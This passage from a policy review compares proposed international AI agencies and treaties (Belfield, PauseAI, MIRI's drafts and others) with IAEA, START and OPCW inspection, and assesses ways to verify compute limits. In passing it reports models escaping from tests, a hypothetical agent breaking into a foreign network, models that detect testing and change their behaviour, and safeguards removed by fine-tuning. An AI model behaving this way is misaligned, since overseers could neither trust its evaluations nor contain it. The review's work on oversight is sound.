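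Belfield does not set out voting rules, but expects the members to be American allies, without China. The obstacles to including China are its general hostility with the United States, its objections to American export controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. An agency of allies could stop its members from undercutting one another's rules, but it could not tell the US government what Chinese developers were training or reassure the Chinese government about American developers.

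The first stages have also become harder since Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024, because the plan was based on President Biden's reporting rule for large training runs, which is no longer in force.

### A treaty with a conditional pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals before outlining a new treaty. Most of the earlier proposals would regulate training above a compute threshold, but the thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. The lowest is 10<sup>21</sup> operations, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which proposes a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. The highest is PauseAI's, at 10<sup>25</sup>.

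Scholefield and colleagues would let national AI safety institutes set and revise the threshold. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each used, which would reveal who was training large models. The institutes would test any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management.

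These duties would apply from the start, and only the pause would be conditional. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, for example through misuse or loss of control, governments would have to make sure its development stopped.

The outline is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. It first puts the burden on the developer, by requiring that the institutes be convinced that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk. It then puts the burden on the institutes, by requiring a pause if they determine that the model *does* pose one. If tests of a model's weapons knowledge were inconclusive, the developer would have to stop under the first rule but could continue under the second.

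Such cases would probably be common. The paper acknowledges that current tests cannot certify a model as safe, and that a model may answer biology questions well but still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

The treaty would have to include the United States and China to be effective, and would ideally cover military models too. It would rely on a network of national institutes instead of a central agency, although according to the proposal, an international body might be better placed to carry out inspections.

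The paper does not explain how the institutes would vote or what would happen if two of them disagreed. Governments may refuse to let foreign officials examine the inner workings of their countries' models. In that case, the American institute would test American models, a Chinese one would test Chinese models, and each would have to trust the other's results. When the paper came out, China had no official institute, though five Chinese organizations together did similar work.

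Each government would enforce a pause on its own developers, and the outline includes no penalty for a government that refused. It relies more on incentives, especially trade and a share of AI's benefits.

### PauseAI's approval agency

PauseAI (2024) proposes an international AI safety agency that would have to approve in advance every deployment and every training run above a set size. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless its safety could be guaranteed. The limit would cover systems with more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (roughly, the number of weights), those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and any that seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

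The agency would first learn of a model when a developer asked to train it. It would oversee large training runs and test the finished models for dangerous capabilities. To catch secret training, governments could track chips, monitor electricity use, reward whistleblowers and inspect data centers and chip factories.

PauseAI wants every UN member state to sign the treaty, but it proposes no voting rules or penalties. It gives 1 billion parameters as an example of a size that would need approval, so the agency would have to review models small enough to run on a phone. Its upper limit, a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4, could no longer keep the world at that level because many stronger models already exist. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own treaty draft.

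PauseAI asks the United States, or California alone, to pause now without waiting for a treaty. But it concedes that no country can be expected to pause for long if the others do not.

### MIRI's two treaty drafts

MIRI has written two versions of the strictest design. Both would forbid developing artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades.

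The two drafts set the same thresholds. Nobody could use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a model, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so its developer could not legally repeat that training.

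The earlier draft is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under its *Article III*, an International Superintelligence Agency would answer to a yearly conference in which each country had one vote. A 15-member council would make most decisions by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the conference would elect the other ten members. No country would have a veto, so the council could approve a surprise inspection in the United States over American objections.

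*Article IV* of that draft would require a government to report any run between the two thresholds before the run began. The report would include all the training code and an estimate of the computation. The agency's staff could also see the training data under supervision. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. It could also ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it found worrying abilities or behavior.

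The newer draft, written by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, is the better guide to MIRI's present view. It replaces the council of 15 with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. They would decide by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff that would run the system. Other countries could join the treaty without getting a council seat. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who holds power over AI and makes the agreement easier to change.

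Inspectors would also see more, because the report on a planned run would have to include all the training data as well as the code. The technical body's staff could read this material at the training site or through a secure system that recorded who viewed what. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it could begin. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The newer draft drops the rule that silence counts as consent, so the United States and China could each block any run of this size in any member country, including the other.

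Stopping a run after it had started could be harder. The technical body could order a pause, but on a plain reading of the voting rules, the United States could veto an order against an American run, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. The rules also seem to require both governments to agree to a surprise inspection. The draft partly makes up for this by having each government use its intelligence services to check on the other.

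To prevent secret training, countries would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so at full speed they would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations but only about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. The hardware limit would therefore make a banned run very slow but do little to stop a developer from hiding a smaller run that needed approval.

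Like the FRONTIER Act's threshold, these limits would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the agency.

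The technical body could lower the thresholds, but this would eventually bring ordinary computers under surveillance. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. The authors call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the halt last. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

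Under MIRI's proposal, a country accused of breaking the agreement would have five days to respond. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Members could restrict trade, freeze assets and deny visas. As a last resort, they could launch cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

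Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and could expose sensitive information. They consider this worthwhile because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. The case is much weaker for someone who thinks the danger is far smaller, or who expects more capable models to help solve the safety problem. Scher and colleagues reply that early versions of such models may not be trustworthy enough to help with safety.

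All of these designs except the conditional treaty would create a new international agency.

| Design | Members | Voting | First information | Later access | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | A few countries at first | Undecided | National laws and enforcement | Companies, if their government asks | Bans on AI-related imports and chip exports |
| IAIA (Belfield) | Probably US allies, without China | Not specified | Shared test results | Remote chip checks, then data center inspections | No advanced chips |
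| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Must include the US and China | Not specified | Cloud companies' reports | Models' inner workings; security and management audits | A pause that each government enforces itself |
| PauseAI's agency | All UN members | Not specified | Requests to train or deploy | Tests, oversight of training, inspections | Refusal of approval; no penalties for countries |
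| MIRI's earlier draft | Open to all countries; council of 15 | Mostly by majority | Code and computation for planned runs | Supervised access to data; copies of the model | Refusal of approval; pause orders |
| MIRI's newer draft | Open to all countries; council of the US and China at first | Consensus, with vetoes | Code, data and computation for planned runs | Inspectors on site; copies of the model | Trade restrictions, up to military action |

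### Where governments stand

Governments have not adopted any of these designs, and none of their recent diplomatic steps would create an agency.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has come closest to asking for an international AI agency. On 23 November 2026, he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In 2023, he supported an AI body similar to the IAEA, so he may have an agency in mind. But he cannot make governments join one or open their companies to inspection.

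On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts could still be useful, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both had models escape from tests.

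The United States and China are talking directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

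The incident channel resembles an early step in MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty gradually. In that plan, the two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each side could verify. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, such a channel would let Washington tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack, but Beijing would have no way to check.

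## Would nuclear-style inspection work for AI?

Several of the international designs borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The comparison works fairly well for the chips and data centers used to train AI models, but much less well for the models themselves.

### How the IAEA works

A country can join the IAEA without letting any inspectors in. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that inspections need the country's consent, which it usually gives by signing a safeguards agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to sign one.

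The government then declares all its nuclear material and lists its nuclear facilities, including those that are empty or under construction. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plants' designs, their operating records and the material itself. The IAEA also installs cameras and tamper-proof seals. If a plant's records show 100 kilograms of uranium but inspectors can account for only 95, the government has to explain the difference.

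The IAEA's director general reports a country's possible violations to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full IAEA membership elects the other 22. The board judges whether the country has complied. It can cut off the IAEA's technical help and suspend the country's membership rights, but only the UN Security Council can impose international sanctions or authorize force. By 2013 the board had reported Iraq, North Korea and Iran to the Security Council, as well as Romania and Libya for information only.

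A safeguards agreement binds the government, even when a private company runs the plant. If the company turned inspectors away and the government could not make it admit them, the government would be in breach. This rule would suit AI, since private companies build most of the leading models.

Nuclear-style inspection would suit AI less well in its treatment of the great powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France to accept inspections. They choose which civilian sites to offer and can withdraw them. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, and each can veto a Security Council resolution against itself.

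The START treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for inspections between rivals. The first let each side make short-notice visits and keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock. MIRI's treaty would similarly place American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centers. But Russia halted inspections under the latest START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. A dispute over Taiwan could similarly end AI inspections.

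### Forty years of widening access

The IAEA's 1957 statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need. In practice, they could go only where a country had agreed to let them, and countries allowed only limited access at first.

| Date | What inspectors could check | What prompted the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Whatever a country agreed to open | President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology without spreading weapons |
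| 1961–1968 | Small reactors, then larger ones, reprocessing plants and fuel factories | Exporters wanted proof that buyers were not using their technology for military purposes |
| 1972 | All nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities | The NPT |
| 1992 | Whether a declaration left anything out | The discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991 |
| 1997 | The whole chain from uranium mines to waste, in countries that accept the Additional Protocol | Iraq and North Korea |

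Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement while it was secretly trying to build a nuclear weapon. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a UN commission uncovered an extensive covert program, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had until then focused mainly on what governments declared. Its inspectors could confirm that Iraq's figures were correct without noticing that they were incomplete.

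In February 1992 the board confirmed that the IAEA had the right and the duty to check that governments' nuclear declarations were both correct and complete. It also required governments to provide designs for a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The board based the first decision on an agreement text it had approved 20 years earlier, so the inspectors already had this power but started using it only after a disaster. An AI agency could also leave its powers unused until after a disaster, even if the law granting them is well written.

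In a second case, inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium in North Korea, and the board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993, according to a Department of Energy timeline (2021). In June 1993, the board asked IAEA staff for ways to strengthen inspections. Some measures, such as taking environmental samples during inspections, needed no new legal authority. The rest became the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997.

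A country that accepts the protocol must report on nuclear research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, as well as on its nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take samples at places the government never declared. Traces of uranium in the dust can reveal work missing from the records.

But the protocol is voluntary. The board had approved 46 individual protocols by December 1999, according to the IAEA. By July 2021, 24 years after the board approved the text, 131 of the 177 countries with comprehensive agreements had one, and about a quarter still did not (IAEA, 2021).

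The IAEA took almost 40 years to get from its statute to the Additional Protocol. Even after the discovery in Iraq, it took six years, which is more time than has passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Inspectors can miss secret work and lose access they once had. An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA has had no access to the key facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The IAEA no longer knows where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is, though it knows Iran had roughly 440 kilograms enriched to 60% before the attack.

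### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can measure how close uranium is to weapons grade. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90%, and the 2015 agreement with Iran set the limit at 3.67%, so an inspector who measures 60% knows that the limit has been exceeded. No instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI model. Training computation is the nearest substitute, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do.

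Tests of a model's abilities fill part of the gap. But recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behavior, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Even full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this problem, which does not arise when inspectors measure a fuel rod.

Model weights are also much harder to keep track of than uranium, because an inventory can reveal stolen uranium but not copied weights. Published weights are easy to alter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. An agency could oversee a model's training but could not recall copies of its weights once they were published. It would keep some influence over their use, because running thousands of copies of a large model at once still takes a lot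 of chips.

Governments also disagree more about AI than they did about the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. A common objection to an "IAEA for AI" is that nothing has united opinion on AI as the bombing of Hiroshima did in 1945. Belfield answered this objection in 2024, when he argued that the leading governments already accepted that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing would show how serious the threat was. Some evidence has since emerged, including the Hugging Face breach and UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, but governments have not agreed on inspections.

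Agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons did not quickly lead to international controls. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the NPT took effect 25 years after it. A treaty that froze AI development while American companies were ahead could look much like the Baruch Plan to China.

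Belfield finds the IAEA's slow start encouraging. The agency's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its inspectors now have intrusive powers in most of the world. An AI agency could likewise begin with modest checks that governments find easy to accept. This is a good answer to the claim that inspection is politically impossible, but it offers little reassurance about speed, because the largest expansion of the IAEA's access came only after its inspectors had missed Iraq's weapons program. Hatz finds that people use the nuclear comparison in several ways, including to show what to avoid, and waiting for a similar failure before strengthening AI inspection is a good example.

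### Counting chips instead of models

Inspecting hardware avoids some of these problems because chips are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. Belfield notes that each item on the international list of sensitive dual-use nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, monitoring the chips in declared data centers, and finding any hidden ones. They consider the first two manageable. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, they could have it switched off and check that it stayed off. A complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on what running chips may do.

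Finding hidden chips is harder, and the IAEA failed at the equivalent task in Iraq. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Large data centers are recognizable by their cooling equipment. In one small trial, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-meter container.

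The table shows these findings and how long each site would need to reach two of the proposed thresholds. The times are based on each chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second without interruption, so real training would take longer.

| H100 chips | Power | Can outsiders find it if nobody hides it? | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations (MIRI's limit) | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> operations (FRONTIER Act's threshold) |
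|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | With difficulty | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost never | 4 months | 32 years |

A treaty that limited training to 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be fairly practical to police, because a site with 1,000 chips would need three years to exceed that limit. The same site could exceed MIRI's lower limit in 12 days. Satellites could not find every site large enough to do this, so MIRI's treaty would depend on informants and on tracking chips from the factory.

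As training methods improve, any treaty would become harder to enforce. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's paper cites, a treaty with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be about as hard to police in a little over four years as MIRI's proposed treaty would be today.

These figures also hold only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined government might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls between October 2024 and May 2025. At 2025 prices that is roughly 5,000 H100s, enough for a data center that satellites might miss. The estimate of what satellites can find comes from a single public analysis, though, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

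### Which checks already work?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware on a scale from ready to use to speculative. Those a treaty would need most were among the least developed. The table covers the main verification methods.

| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centers | How many chips there are and whether they are running | Ready |
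| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centers | Worked above 10 MW in a small trial (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Electricity records | Sites that use a lot of power all day | Ready, but cannot separate AI from other heavy use |
| Cloud companies' records | Which customers are training AI | 95% accurate with cooperative companies; untested against evasion |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | Possible soon with existing chips |
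| Network taps | What data chips exchange | Design only |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Whether the developer trained the model as it said | Early research |
| Meters built into chips | How much computation a chip has done | No working prototype |

For the rerunning method, a developer would save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could then repeat a few stretches of the training and check that the results match. Network taps would provide another kind of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. The design is schematic, and the device could not detect an undeclared cluster.

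Meters inside chips would be the most direct check, but Ansari cites an estimate that implies a wait of at least five and a half years. Developing the meters would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Meanwhile, China is trying to build its own advanced chips, and success would reduce the leverage that a few suppliers now provide.

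The meters would only need to make tampering visible. Someone can cut an IAEA seal, but inspectors will see that it is broken. Ansari argues that AI chips need only meet the same standard, because a government could tamper with a few chips in a laboratory but would struggle to alter thousands without leaving evidence.

People could supply some of the missing evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The three human layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research improves them. The human layers could start with little preparation, though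 nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes informants.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) emphasize in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can also make up for immature technology. Two governments that badly wanted an agreement could put inspectors in each other's data centers now, but they would have to accept much more intrusion than if chips could report on themselves.

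### Inspecting companies without taking their secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has more experience than the IAEA with companies that worry about their trade secrets. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectors regularly visit private factories, because some chemicals used to make pesticides and plastics can also be used to make weapons.

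The inspectors must keep what they learn confidential. During the most intrusive inspections, a company can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers if it shows in another way that it is obeying the rules. When inspectors analyze a sample, they can set their instruments to recognize only chemicals relevant to the convention, so the result shows whether the factory has handled a nerve agent without revealing anything about its commercial products.

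AI inspectors could work in a similar way, running agreed tests on a developer's own computers and leaving with only the scores. This would be less reliable than chemical inspection, because nobody can yet list what to look for in a model's weights the way chemists can list the molecules they look for.

Without such protections, a country might refuse inspections. The United States rejected a proposed system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information, Wasil and colleagues report. The convention still has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a secret biological weapons program until defectors exposed the program.

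The OPCW's strongest power has also gone largely unused. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A government that accuses a rival risks a counter-accusation, and embarrassment if the search finds nothing. MIRI's newer draft could have the same problem, since it seems to require both the United States and China to agree to a surprise inspection. An AI agency would be better off choosing some sites at random, so that inspectors could visit without any government making an accusation.
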